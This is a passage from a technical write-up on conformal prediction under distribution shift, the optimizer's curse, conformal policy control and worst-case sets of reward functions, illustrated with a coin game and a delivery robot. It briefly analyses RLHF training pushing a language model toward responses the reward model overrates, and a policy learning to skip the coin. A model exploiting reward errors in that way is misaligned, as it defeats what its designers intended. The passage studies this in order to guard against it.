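Lin and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, with 1,000 decision makers for each of two problems. They used 60% of the data for fitting, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing, and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the average reduction in excess cost compared with using a single estimate. The ranges span different target coverage levels.

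| Problem | Excess cost under the true weights | Excess cost as decision makers perceive it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path (120 weights) | 20.1–30.4% lower | 15.0–23.2% lower |
| Knapsack, i.e. choosing items within a budget (10 weights) | 40.3–57.0% lower | 13.5–20.1% lower |

These gains are substantial, but they don't seem to come from covering the true weights. Results improved quickly as the target coverage rose to 50%, then levelled off or became slightly worse. Lin and colleagues also construct a small example in which the single estimate makes a good decision and a terrible one look equally good. The ordinary method then picks between such decisions at random, and in one version its choice is on average 35 worse than the best decision. The worst-case rule reduces this gap to zero even when the set is too narrow to contain the true weights, because any spread around the estimate includes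 weights under which the terrible decision looks worse. The rule helps here by making the decision robust to small errors in the estimate, which doesn't require coverage.

### Whether a novel task counts as one more draw

If the intended rewards of past tasks were known and a new task were exchangeable with the old ones, calibration over tasks would give the worst-case rule the guarantee it needs. The new task isn't exchangeable if the designers turn to the method because the task is unlike anything before it. The odd task is then always the new one, as the level with the moved coin was, instead of being equally likely to be any of them. The past tasks with known intended rewards are also a biased sample, since they are probably the ones whose rewards were easiest to specify.

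Every past task was once new, so the designers could replay their history, predict each task's reward from the tasks before it, and record how wrong each prediction was. They could then treat the error on a novel task as one more in that series. This is plausible when a robot moves from one warehouse to the next, as long as the errors aren't growing, but less plausible when it first moves from warehouses to a hospital. The designers could calibrate moves of that size separately, but they would need at least nine earlier ones. Without separate calibration, the guarantee is only an average over all tasks, and the misses can fall on the most novel ones.

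## How much distribution shift can a conformal guarantee absorb?

Statisticians have extended conformal prediction to new cases that are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. Each extension instead requires the designers to know something about the shift, such as exactly how the mix of situations has changed, which kinds of change are possible, or only that the change is small. We assume for now that the change comes from outside, as when somebody moves a robot to a new site, and not from the agent's own choices.

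### When the designers know the shift

Tibshirani and colleagues showed that conformal prediction still works under covariate shift, where only the mix of situations changes, if the designers know how much more or less common each situation has become. They express this as a weight, the likelihood ratio

w(x) = (probability of x among new cases) ÷ (probability of x among calibration cases).

When situations vary continuously, densities replace the probabilities. A kind of run that made up 1% of the calibration runs and 5% of the new ones has a weight of 5.

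Only one line of the rank argument has to change. Imagine that somebody mixes up the 99 calibration runs and the new run, with the correct rating attached to each, and asks which of the 100 is the new one. Under exchangeability, the answer is each run with probability 1/100. Under covariate shift, the likelihood that run i is the new one is

p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x₁₀₀) × w(xᵢ) × (the probability of the ratings given the situations),

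where p is the distribution of situations in the calibration data. Multiplying by w(xᵢ) replaces run i's old probability with its new one. The other factors are the same whichever run is new, so the probability that run i is the new one is its weight divided by the total weight of all 100 runs.

The procedure uses these probabilities in place of 1/100:

1. Divide the weight of each run, including the new one, by the total weight. This gives each run a share, and the shares add up to 1.
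2. Place each calibration run's share at its misfit score, and the new run's share at an infinite score.
3. Add up the shares from the lowest score upwards. The threshold is the score at which the sum reaches 90%.
4. Build the prediction set from this threshold as before.

The new run's share of the weight goes to an infinite score because its real score is unknown. This doesn't change whether the set covers the correct rating, since the threshold is the same for any score above it. If the weights are right, coverage is at least 90% for any number of calibration runs.

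The infinite score matters most when the new situation used to be rare. Take 99 calibration runs that each have a weight of 1:

| Weight of the new run | Share at the infinite score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 90th smallest score |
| 5 | 4.8% | 94th smallest score |
| 11 | 10.0% | 99th smallest score, which is the highest |
| 12 | 10.8% | infinite |

Once the new run's weight exceeds 11, the calibration runs hold less than 90% of the total weight, and the prediction set must contain every answer. To avoid this, the calibration runs' total weight must be at least nine times the new run's weight. Calibration weights average about 1, so a situation that has become 100 times more common requires about 900 calibration runs.

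Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 NASA measurements of airfoil noise. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear model to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter, and resampled from the rest to create a test set in which low sound frequencies were more common. Ordinary conformal prediction averaged 90.2% coverage without the shift and 82.2% with it. Using the true weights raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

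Designers seldom know the true weights, but they can estimate them from new situations that nobody has judged yet. They train a classifier to tell new situations from calibration ones, and the odds it gives that a situation x is new are proportional to the weight w(x). In the airfoil experiment, weights estimated with either of two kinds of classifier gave 91.0% coverage. The test was favourable because there were only five features and the shift had exactly the form that one of the classifiers assumes.

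Weighting can also make coverage vary more from one calibration set to another, because a few heavily weighted runs can dominate the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of runs is (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights). If 90 of the 99 calibration runs have a weight of 0.5 and the other nine have a weight of 6, the effective number is only about 28.

If the designers use weights v instead of the true weights w, both scaled to average 1 over the calibration distribution, coverage falls short of the target by at most half their average absolute difference, ½ E|v(X) − w(X)|. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) credits this result to Lei and Candès. For example, if long levels now make up 30% of cases but the designers' weights imply 20%, the shortfall is at most 10 percentage points.

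### When the designers know which shifts are possible

Designers who can't predict the new mix of cases may still be able to list which kinds could become more or less common. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) uses a single calibration for all the shifts that such a list can describe.

For the coin game, the list might contain short levels, long levels and levels with many obstacles. The groups may overlap. Each has a function φ that equals 1 for its members and 0 for everything else, and the family of shifts consists of all those whose likelihood ratio has the form

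w = β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + … + β_dφ_d.

The threshold is now a sum of the same form instead of a single number, so it can differ between groups. The method chooses the sum's coefficients by quantile regression, which minimises a total loss over the calibration scores. For a 90% target, each score adds 0.9 to the loss for every unit it is above its threshold, or 0.1 for every unit it is below. At the minimum, about 90% of the scores in each group lie below their thresholds.

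This protects against the whole family because coverage after a shift is a weighted average of coverage before it. Let c be 1 when the set contains the correct answer and 0 when it doesn't. The regression makes the calibration average of φ × (c − 0.9) roughly zero for each φ, so the average of w × (c − 0.9) is roughly zero for every w in the family. Weighting by w turns the old distribution into the new one, so coverage under the new one is also about 90%.

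"About" depends on the sample size. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, coverage differs from 90% by at most

B × (C√(d/n) + d/n + 0.9√(2 ln(4/δ)/n))

for every shift in the family whose weights never exceed B. Here n is the number of calibration cases, d is the number of functions and C is a constant. The theorem assumes i.i.d. calibration cases and no ties between scores, though adding random noise can break ties. With 10,000 cases, δ = 0.05 and B = 10, the last term alone allows an error of 27 percentage points. Actual errors may be much smaller, but the bound is of little use for large B unless the calibration set is huge.

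The functions may depend on the judgement as well as the situation, so the family can include some changes in the correct judgement, such as failures becoming more common among long levels. In one of their experiments, the task was to predict whether online comments were toxic. The comments fell into 16 overlapping groups, defined by the demographic attributes they mentioned and whether they were toxic. The method came closest to the target coverage across groups when there were more than 500 calibration cases per group on average. With 250, it did worse than a simpler method that sets one threshold for toxic comments and another for the rest.

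### When the designers know only that the shift is small

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they have no cases in common. "The set contains the correct answer" is an event, so a shift can reduce its probability by at most this distance. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, give a short proof along these lines. Barber and Tibshirani's bound gives the same limit when all the weights are 1, which is equivalent to ordinary conformal prediction.

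With a 90% target, coverage is still at least 85% at a distance of 0.05 and at least 60% at a distance of 0.3. At a distance of 0.9 or more, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

If the designers can bound the shift in advance, they can calibrate at a higher level to compensate. Cauchois and colleagues proposed a method for this, which *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) describes and extends. The method measures shifts by an f-divergence, the average of f(w) over the calibration distribution. Here w is the likelihood ratio for whole cases, situation and judgement together, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(w) = ½|w − 1| gives the total variation distance, and f(w) = (w − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence.

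Let ρ be the largest divergence the designers want to allow. If a set has coverage β before the shift, its lowest possible coverage afterwards is the smallest z for which

β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.

The designers calibrate at the level β that makes this lowest coverage 90%. For total variation, the lowest coverage is β − ρ, where ρ is the limit on the shift, so a limit of 0.05 means calibrating at 95%. A limit above 0.1 would need a level above 100%, so the set has to contain every answer.

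If the chi-squared divergence is at most ρ, the coverage of a set calibrated at level β can fall to β − √(ρβ(1 − β)). A divergence of 1 is a large shift, such as when half of the old cases disappear and the other half become twice as common. Under the worst shift of this size, the cases that an ordinary 90% set misses become four times as common, and coverage drops to 60%. Calibrating at about 99.2% restores 90% coverage but requires at least 118 calibration cases.

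Ai and Ren argue that guarding against every shift within the limit can be too conservative. New situations show how the mix has changed even if nobody has judged them, so they correct for this change by reweighting. They apply the worst-case limit only to changes in how people would judge a given situation. The designers can't estimate these changes from unjudged cases, so they have to choose the limit themselves.

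Another approach suits changes that build up over time. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration case a fixed weight between 0 and 1, and the new case a weight of 1. Unlike likelihood ratios, these weights don't depend on what the cases turn out to contain. Designers might choose them by age, so that recent cases count for more. Whatever the joint distribution of the data, coverage is at least

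1 − α − Σ ŵᵢ × d(Z, Zⁱ),

where ŵᵢ is case i's share of the total weight, Z is the whole sequence of cases including the new one, Zⁱ is the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped, and d is the total variation distance.

The sum is small if cases unlike the new one have little weight. If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the full guarantee holds for any weights. Weighting by likelihood ratios doesn't ensure this, because wrong ratios can reduce coverage even when nothing has shifted. But low weights leave less data to work with, and if every calibration case has weight 0, the set contains every answer.

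Suppose each case's weight is 0.99 times that of the case after it. If cases are independent and the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 per step in total variation, coverage falls by at most 2 percentage points. After an abrupt change, the loss in coverage is at most 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of judged cases since the change. This limit is 100 percentage points right after the change, so there is no guarantee at that point, and it falls to about 5 percentage points after 300 cases.

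Barber and colleagues applied these weights to 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. At a 90% target, the ordinary method had 85.2% coverage and the weighted one had 89.0%. On shuffled records, which are exchangeable, the ordinary method had 89.9% coverage, so the earlier shortfall came from the order of the data. Coverage can fall further when the shift is abrupt. Barber and colleagues also calibrated an ordinary method on county results from the 2020 US presidential election in the Eastern time zone. Its coverage in the rest of the country was 74.3%.

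### Coverage measured on harder cases

Correia and Louizos measured how far coverage falls when an image classifier is tested on harder pictures. One dataset, ImageNet-C, adds 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and fog, to photographs from 1,000 categories. The other, iWildCam, contains wildlife photographs with naturally occurring shifts. They compared ordinary conformal prediction to a method based on estimated likelihood ratios and to their own method.

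The method uses 300 unlabelled new images to choose weights for the calibration cases. The classifier assigns a misfit score to every possible label of an image, so the correct label's score must be one of these known scores. The method constructs one distribution of scores by giving each image a random label, and another by drawing labels from the classifier's own probabilities. The true distribution usually lies between the two. The method then chooses the weights that minimise a bound on the loss of coverage.

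| Images (target coverage 90%) | Coverage, ordinary method | Coverage, estimated likelihood ratios | Coverage, Correia and Louizos's weights | Labels per set, ordinary method | Labels per set if calibrated on labelled new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, mildest corruption | 78.7% | 84.0% | 94.8% | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet-C, medium | 58.7% | 71.7% | 93.5% | 3.3 | 80.1 |
| ImageNet-C, most severe | 29.8% | 48.2% | 84.0% | 3.3 | 338.6 |
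| iWildCam | 79.6% | 80.3% | 88.2% | 24.4 | 51.6 |

The ordinary sets hardly grow as coverage collapses, so their size gives no useful warning. The last column shows that better calibration can't solve the whole problem. On the most severely corrupted images, even a method calibrated on labelled examples of such images needs sets containing about 339 of the 1,000 possible labels to reach roughly 90% coverage, because the classifier can no longer recognise much.

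Correia and Louizos's weights recover most of the lost coverage, even though a badly corrupted photograph would almost never turn up among clean ones. One likely reason is that coverage depends only on misfit scores, and some clean photographs are hard enough to score as high as corrupted ones. But the weights don't guarantee 90% coverage, and Correia and Louizos warn that the weights can make coverage worse when there is little or no shift.

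*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction in reinforcement learning, but its guarantee covers a different kind of event. The method trains language models by sampling several attempts at each problem and rewarding those that an automatic checker accepts. To save computation on mathematics problems, it forms a prediction set from the answers sampled so far and stops sampling when the set contains a single answer. The guarantee is that the set contains the known correct answer to a new problem with at least the chosen probability.

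Calibration uses 200 problems from each benchmark and is repeated every 50 training steps. Measured coverage was never more than 0.2 percentage points below the target, but the thresholds had been freshly calibrated on the same kind of problem. If thresholds calibrated on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, were carried over to harder domains, the theory would allow a loss of coverage that grows with the total variation distance between the two distributions. In both cases the checker already has the correct answer, so the reward is not in doubt, and high coverage is no evidence that a method can cover an unknown reward function.

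### The coin game under each assumption

These methods require either that a new situation overlaps with the old ones and its correct judgement stays the same, or that the change stays within a known limit. In the coin game, for example, 99 ordinary calibration levels might all have a misfit score of 0, while in a new level the character reaches the right end without the coin.

There is no overlap, so the weight of the new level is infinite and the prediction set contains both "success" and "failure". This is the correct set, but estimated weights may not produce it. In the airfoil experiment, one of the classifiers sometimes gave a case a probability of 1 of being new, which implies an infinite weight. To avoid numerical problems, Tibshirani and colleagues kept its probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99.

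With the same limits in the coin game, a classifier that perfectly separated old levels from new ones would give each calibration level a weight of about 0.01 and each new level a weight of 99. With 99 calibration levels, the set still contains both labels, including the correct one. Adding more calibration data can remove the correct label. With 100,000 levels, the calibration weights add up to about 1,010, which is more than nine times 99, so the threshold becomes finite. Every calibration score is 0, so the threshold is 0 and the set is {success}, which is wrong.

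The requirement that judgements stay unchanged fails if a run is described only by the character's path. The paths on new levels may look just like the old ones, in which case the estimated weights are all about 1 and the set is again {success}. But the correct judgement of a path to the right end has changed from "success" to "failure", and no amount of unjudged data would reveal the change.

Assuming a limit on the size of the shift doesn't help either, because the total variation distance between ordinary levels and levels with a moved coin is 1 and the chi-squared divergence is infinite. Calibrating at 99% instead of 90% makes no difference, because the highest of 99 zeros is still 0. After a long history of ordinary levels, fixed weights that shrink by 1% per case would make the set include both labels only once people had judged ten such failures, so this remedy depends on feedback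 collected after the shift.

If only 2% of later levels have a moved coin, the distance is 0.02 and average coverage is still at least 88%. But as before, all the misses can fall on those levels.

The designers could create overlap by moving the coin in 1% of calibration levels. If all later levels had a moved coin, the moved-coin calibration levels would each have a weight of 100 and the rest a weight of 0. The designers would need at least nine moved-coin levels for a finite threshold, or about 900 calibration levels in total. Even then, if well over a tenth of the runs on the moved-coin levels reached the right end without the coin, the threshold would be 1 and every set would contain both labels. Reweighting restores coverage but does not correct the model's confusion of the right end with the coin. If the designers used these two-label sets to filter reward functions, they would keep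 "reach the coin" along with every other hypothesis in the class.

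## What happens when the agent's own choices cause the shift?

An agent can cause the shift itself when it uses calibration data from an earlier policy to find a better one, then follows the new policy. This creates two separate problems. The new policy leads to a different mix of situations, which would happen even if the designers had chosen it at random. The agent also chose the policy because its estimates for that policy were high, and an estimate can be high because it is wrong. Correcting for the change in distribution does not correct for this selection effect.

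### Selection without any change in distribution

Suppose an agent must choose among 20 actions and has a lower bound on the value of each. Each bound holds with probability 95%, and the bounds fail independently. The probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The agent picks the action with the highest lower bound, and a lower bound fails when it exceeds the action's true value. If all 20 actions have the same true value, every failed bound is higher than every bound that holds, so the agent picks an action with a failed bound whenever there is one. The bound on its chosen action is then wrong 64% of the time, although each bound alone is wrong only 5% of the time. With 100 equally good actions, it is wrong over 99% of the time. The effect is weaker when one action is far better than the rest, because errors then seldom change the choice.

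Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues explain in *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) that it arises even when the estimates are right on average. It also gets worse over repeated rounds, because optimisation moves the agent away from situations where its estimates were reliable.

The designers could use the union bound to make all 20 bounds hold together, by lowering each one's error rate to 0.25%. This won't work for an agent that chooses among whole policies, because it has far too many options. Fresh judgements of the chosen action would also remove the bias, but the agent would usually have to take the action to get them. A candidate set that contains the intended reward avoids the problem, because each policy's worst-case value over the set is a valid lower bound, for all policies at once.

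### Feedback covariate shift

In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (2022), Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues consider an engineer who wants a protein that glows more brightly than any she has measured. She fits a model to the measured proteins, then draws new ones from a distribution that favours high predictions. A protein's brightness doesn't depend on how she found it, so this is a covariate shift. However, the new proteins depend on the old measurements, because different measurements would have produced a different model. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift.

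Ordinary likelihood-ratio weights assume that the new case is independent of the old ones. To allow for the dependence, we can return to the question behind the weights, which is how likely each protein is to be the new one. If protein i were the new one, the engineer would have trained her model on all the others, including the protein that is actually new. Her model, and so her design distribution, would have been slightly different. The weight of protein i is therefore

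(probability of protein i under the design distribution that the other proteins would have produced) ÷ (probability of protein i in the original data).

Nobody has measured the new protein yet, so the engineer must recompute the weights for every brightness it might have. In general this means retraining the model for each protein and each candidate brightness. For some simple models, such as ridge regression, one round of retraining per protein is enough.

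With these weights, coverage is at least 1 − α for any number of proteins, though the theorem still requires overlap. Because the engineer wrote the design procedure herself, she can often compute its probabilities exactly, while designers who face an outside shift would have to estimate them. If data are plentiful, she can also keep the calibration proteins out of training, so they have no influence on the model and ordinary likelihood-ratio weighting works.

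Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,192 related fluorescent proteins with known brightness, using 96 to 384 of them for training. For blue fluorescence and a 90% target, coverage never rose above 92.4%, so the intervals were not much wider than necessary. But when the engineer had only 96 training proteins and strongly favoured high predictions, many intervals included every brightness in the dataset. In a second experiment, on virus proteins used in gene therapy, more than 17% of designs had infinite prediction sets at the most aggressive setting.

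The results for red fluorescence show why the intervals are useful. Favouring high predictions more strongly kept raising the average predicted brightness, so an engineer who looked only at predictions would have had no reason to stop. But going beyond a moderate setting lowered the share of designs whose entire interval was above the brightness of a known parent protein.

### Validity for any joint distribution

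Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extend this reasoning as far as it will go. Suppose again that somebody mixes up 99 calibration cases and one new case. The probability that case i is the new one is

(sum of f over all orderings that put case i last) ÷ (sum of f over all orderings),

where f is the joint probability density of the whole sequence. If the cases are exchangeable, f is the same for every ordering and the ratio is 1/100. Under covariate shift, the ratio simplifies to the likelihood-ratio weights. Prinster and colleagues prove that these simplifications are only a convenience. If the full ratio supplies the weights, coverage is at least 1 − α for any joint distribution that has a density.

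This doesn't make conformal prediction immune to distribution shift, because the user has to know f, apart from factors that are the same for every ordering. Someone who knew all of f would already know how people judge each situation and would have little use for conformal prediction. The sums also have far too many terms to compute, since 100 cases have about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings.

A valid prediction set can also be useless. If the new policy reaches a situation that the earlier policies could never have reached, the set again contains every possible answer because the policies do not overlap there.

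The theorem becomes usable when most of f cancels. Consider an agent that chooses situations one after another, with each choice depending on everything it has seen so far. The density is then a product of two parts:

f = (the agent's probability of choosing each situation, given the earlier cases) × (the probability of each judgement, given its situation).

If people judge each situation the same way whenever it comes up, the second part is the same for every ordering, so it cancels. This leaves only the agent's own choice probabilities, which the agent can compute.

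Five choices after 32 calibration cases still leave a sum of about 52 million terms, so Prinster and colleagues estimate the weights from only the last few choices. In simulated protein design with a neural network, estimates based on the last three or four choices kept coverage at or above the target for all ten rounds, though some of the intervals were infinite. Methods that ignored the feedback, or allowed for only one round of it, fell below the target. In active learning, where a model requests labels for the cases it is least sure about, coverage held for 70 rounds.

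These prediction sets apply to a policy chosen in advance. If an agent computes them for several policies and then picks the policy whose sets look best, the selection problem returns.

### Letting calibration choose the policy

Conformal policy control handles selection by including the choice of policy in the calibration. It aims to keep some observed loss below a limit α on average. The loss might be 1 when an action breaks a rule and 0 otherwise.

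1. Start with a safe reference policy, meaning one whose average loss is at most α.
2. Run it, and record each action and its loss.
3. Train an optimised policy by any method, but keep some of the recorded actions for calibration.
4. Combine the two policies. For each action, take either the optimised policy's probability or β times the safe policy's probability, whichever is smaller. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The number β is the cap.
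5. Try caps from the smallest upwards. For each cap, reweight the recorded losses by how much more likely the capped policy is to take each action. Add one imaginary action with the largest possible loss and the largest possible weight. Stop when the weighted average first exceeds α, and keep the cap before that.
6. To act, draw an action from the optimised policy and accept it with probability β × (safe probability) ÷ (optimised probability), or with certainty if this is more than 1. If it is rejected, draw again. This technique, called rejection sampling, yields the capped policy without any need to compute the rescaling.

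Suppose a delivery robot chooses among four routes and has made 999 recorded trips under its safe policy. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Trips that broke a rule | Safe policy | Optimised policy | Capped, β = 2 | Capped, β = 10 | Capped, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 9 of 899 | 90% | 10% | 33% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Route B | 9 of 90 | 9% | 30% | 60% | 60% | 37.5% |
| Route C | 5 of 10 | 1% | 40% | 7% | 20% | 50% |
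| Route D | no trips | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted average loss | | 2.4% | unknown | 10.3% | 17.8% | 32.3% |

If the designers accept a loss of 15% and try these three caps, they keep β = 2. The robot then takes route B much more often than before but seldom takes route C, where half of the recorded trips broke a rule.

The search helps against selection because it stops at the first failure. It can't skip past a bad cap to a bolder one that happens to look acceptable. Some selection remains, since the same data both set the cap and vouch for it, and the theorem includes a term for this. Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most

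α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case replaces another. With α = 0.15, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is about 19%. The theorem also assumes exact weights. These are too expensive to compute in practice, so the experiments used approximations.

### Three experiments

The first experiment tested a companion method that sets a threshold for filtering answers instead of a cap on a policy. The data were GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to about 4,850 medical questions, split into separate claims. The method removed low-confidence claims to limit the average share of false claims among those left. Prinster and colleagues tried 20 limits from 0.5% to 10%, and the measured share was at or below the limit each time. The method also kept at least as many true claims as competing methods, and often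 many more. GPT-3.5-Turbo also labeled the claims as true or false by checking each one against a reference answer.

The second experiment applied policy control to active learning on three datasets, about robot arms, airfoil noise and medical spending. The learner started with 48 records and requested ten more, with a 20% limit on how often its requests broke an artificial constraint. Policy control kept violations within the limit while the learner's prediction error fell. In some cases the final error was lower than without control.

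In the third, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a task modeled on the design of biological molecules. Without policy control, more than 80% of its proposals soon became invalid. Policy control kept the invalid share in line with the chosen limit while the proposals kept improving. Limits above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations. This is encouraging for efficiency, but a policy allowed to fail more than 60% of the time isn't safe in the ordinary sense.

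### What policy control assumes

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The designers already have a policy whose average loss is within the limit.
- Somebody observes the loss of every recorded action, and the loss has a known maximum.
- The environment is stationary, so the same mix of situations keeps arising and each action keeps having the same consequences.
- The designers can compute how likely each policy is to take each action.
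- The safe and optimised policies overlap, meaning that neither takes actions the other never would.

Like conformal coverage, the guarantee is also only an average over situations.

Overlap fails on route D because the safe policy takes it with probability zero. The cap is a multiple of that probability, so the capped policy never takes route D either. This is prudent, since the robot has no data on the route. But it also means that policy control can only make the safe policy's rarer choices more common, and can't certify a new kind of behaviour.

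The restriction is tighter for long plans. If a new policy is twice as likely as the safe one to take each of 20 successive actions, it is about a million (2²⁰) times as likely to carry out the whole sequence. Reweighting sequences by ratios that large would take an enormous amount of calibration data.

### A bound on reward error

Another result puts an upper bound on the average error of a reward model after the agent has changed its behaviour. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward model fitted to people's preferences.

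Let w be how many times more likely a given prompt and response are under the trained language model than in the reward model's training data. Tang and colleagues prove that the average predicted reward differs from the average intended reward by at most

√(1 + χ²) × √L.

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (w − 1)² over the training distribution, and L is the reward model's mean squared error on that distribution. The average error under the new policy equals the average of w × error under the training distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(1 + χ²) × √L, because the average of w² is 1 + χ².

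For example, suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and √L is 0.05. If the language model learns to produce only responses that made up 1% of the training distribution, w is 100 for those responses and 0 for all others. The coefficient √(1 + χ²) is then 10, and the bound is 0.5. The actual gap can be this large, because a reward model that overrates those responses by 0.5 and is perfect on the other 99% has a √L of 0.05. Training for high scores pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model overrates.

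This bound holds for all policies at once, unlike the separate bounds on 20 actions, so it remains valid whichever policy is selected. However, it requires overlap and a finite χ².

Tang and colleagues also show that the coefficient is at most the product of one factor for prompts and another for responses. The developers can in principle calculate the second factor from the two policies' probabilities, but the first depends on what users ask. The main obstacle is L, because it measures error against the intended reward, which developers usually can't determine from preference labels. The bound limits how much an error can grow, but developers can't use it to find out how large the error was to begin with.

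### The parts of the shift the agent can't compute

These methods are an advance on estimating an unknown shift, because an agent can compute how its own behaviour has changed. But it can't compute how the world will respond to an unfamiliar action or how people ought to judge the result, so the methods infer both from the old data and assume they haven't changed. The methods also don't produce a set of reward functions, so they can't determine which hypotheses to keep for the worst-case rule.

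They can still prevent some of the harm that a missing hypothesis would cause. Suppose that in ordinary coin-game levels, an optimised policy learns to jump over the coin because that gets it to the right end faster. If the safe policy makes the same jump in 1% of its runs, and people record each missed coin as a loss, those runs get large weights and the cap stays low. This requires correct scores, but not a correct reward function. If people score only whether the character reached the right end, they record no loss for the jump, and policy control may allow it to become routine.

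If somebody else moves the coin, correct scores on the old levels don't help. The safe policy ran to the right end on every ordinary level and always collected the coin, so its recorded loss is zero. On the new level it would still run to the right end and miss the coin. The cap only compares what the two policies would do in the current level, so the optimised policy can do the same.

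## Which sets of reward functions keep their guarantee in new situations?

A conformal guarantee concerns a new case, so it depends on where that case comes from. The claim that the intended reward R₀ belongs to the candidate set C doesn't involve any case. If R₀ is in C when a robot leaves the warehouse, it is still in C when the robot reaches the hospital, because the move changes neither R₀ nor C. The claim could become false if the designers changed their minds about what they want, but the agent's own choices can't make it false, however many policies it searches through.

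The statistical problem is to make the statement probably true in the first place. The method depends on the evidence, which may be error-free judgements, noisy comparisons, demonstrations, or a stream of observations that the agent influences. All the methods assume realizability, which may fail in practice.

### Deleting contradicted hypotheses

The simplest case has a finite hypothesis class and judgements that are never wrong. The designers delete every reward hypothesis that contradicts a judgement, so R₀ always remains. Coverage is 100%, no matter how few runs people score or how the designers choose them.

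In the coin game, both reward functions fit the ordinary levels, so both stay in the set. With the invented values from the earlier example, their scores differ once somebody moves the coin:

| Run | "Reach the coin" | "Reach the right end" | Range across the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary level, straight to the right end | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Coin moved, straight to the right end | 0 | 10 | 0 to 10 |
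| Coin moved, fetch the coin and stop | 10 | 0 | 0 to 10 |
| Coin moved, fetch the coin, then the right end | 10 | 7 | 7 to 10 |

The shift widens the ranges, but each range still includes the correct score. The conformal set for the straight run was as narrow as on ordinary levels and did not include the correct score. An agent with the two reward functions can also detect that they disagree before anyone judges a run on the new level, so under the worst-case rule it chooses the detour.

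Overlap still affects how wide the ranges are. If the scored runs are i.i.d., a hypothesis that is wrong about more than a share ε of such runs survives N judgements with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. With 1,000 hypotheses and 1,000 judgements, there is at least a 95% chance that every survivor is wrong about less than 1% of runs of the same kind, but the survivors can disagree about everything on other kinds of run.

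This method's weakness is that one mistaken judgement can permanently delete R₀. If each judgement independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 judgements is 63%.

### Noisy comparisons

A method for fallible judges should delete a hypothesis only when the evidence against it is strong. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this for comparisons, where a person sees two runs and picks the better one. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, assumes that the probability of picking run 1 over run 0 is

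Φ(R₀(run 1) − R₀(run 0)),

where Φ is a known increasing function. A common choice is the logistic function, Φ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With a reward gap of 2, the person then picks the better run 88% of the time.

Under this model, each reward hypothesis assigns a probability to every answer people gave. The product of these probabilities is the hypothesis's likelihood. FREEHAND works as follows:

1. Find the reward function with the highest log-likelihood.
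2. Keep every function in the class whose log-likelihood is within a slack ζ of the highest.
3. Choose the policy whose lowest value across this set is highest, after subtracting the value of some reference behaviour under the same reward function.

Comparisons show only differences between runs, so the worst-case rule needs a common reference point for the hypotheses, which the subtraction provides. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the runs in the dataset as the reference. A policy that reproduces those runs scores zero under every hypothesis, so the chosen policy's worst-case score is at least zero. If R₀ is in the set, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the behaviour in the data.

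For a finite class of K hypotheses, a short argument shows how much slack is enough to keep R₀.

1. Take any hypothesis R, and divide its likelihood by that of R₀. If R₀ and the choice model generated the answers, this ratio averages at most 1.
2. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 reaches K/δ with probability at most δ/K. (This is Markov's inequality.)
3. By the union bound, the probability that any of the K ratios reaches K/δ is at most δ.
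4. So with probability at least 1 − δ, no hypothesis beats R₀ by more than ln(K/δ) in log-likelihood, and a slack of ln(K/δ) keeps R₀ in the set.

With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, the slack is ln(20,000), or about 9.9. The argument works even if the pairs of runs don't resemble each other or later runs, and even if the designers choose each pair based on earlier answers. For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues replace K with a bracketing number, which is how many narrow bands it takes to enclose all the class's predictions.

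However, the argument requires the right choice model. Suppose the coin is too small to see in the videos, so people always prefer a run that reaches the right end to one that only fetches the coin. Suppose also that each hypothesis scores its preferred run 2 higher than the other. Each answer then has probability 0.88 under "reach the right end" and 0.12 under "reach the coin", a difference of 2 in log-likelihood. After five answers the difference is 10, which exceeds the slack of 9.9, so the method deletes "reach the coin", the intended reward. The method tolerates random mistakes at the rate the choice model predicts, but not mistakes that all favour the same wrong hypothesis.

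### How missing overlap limits performance

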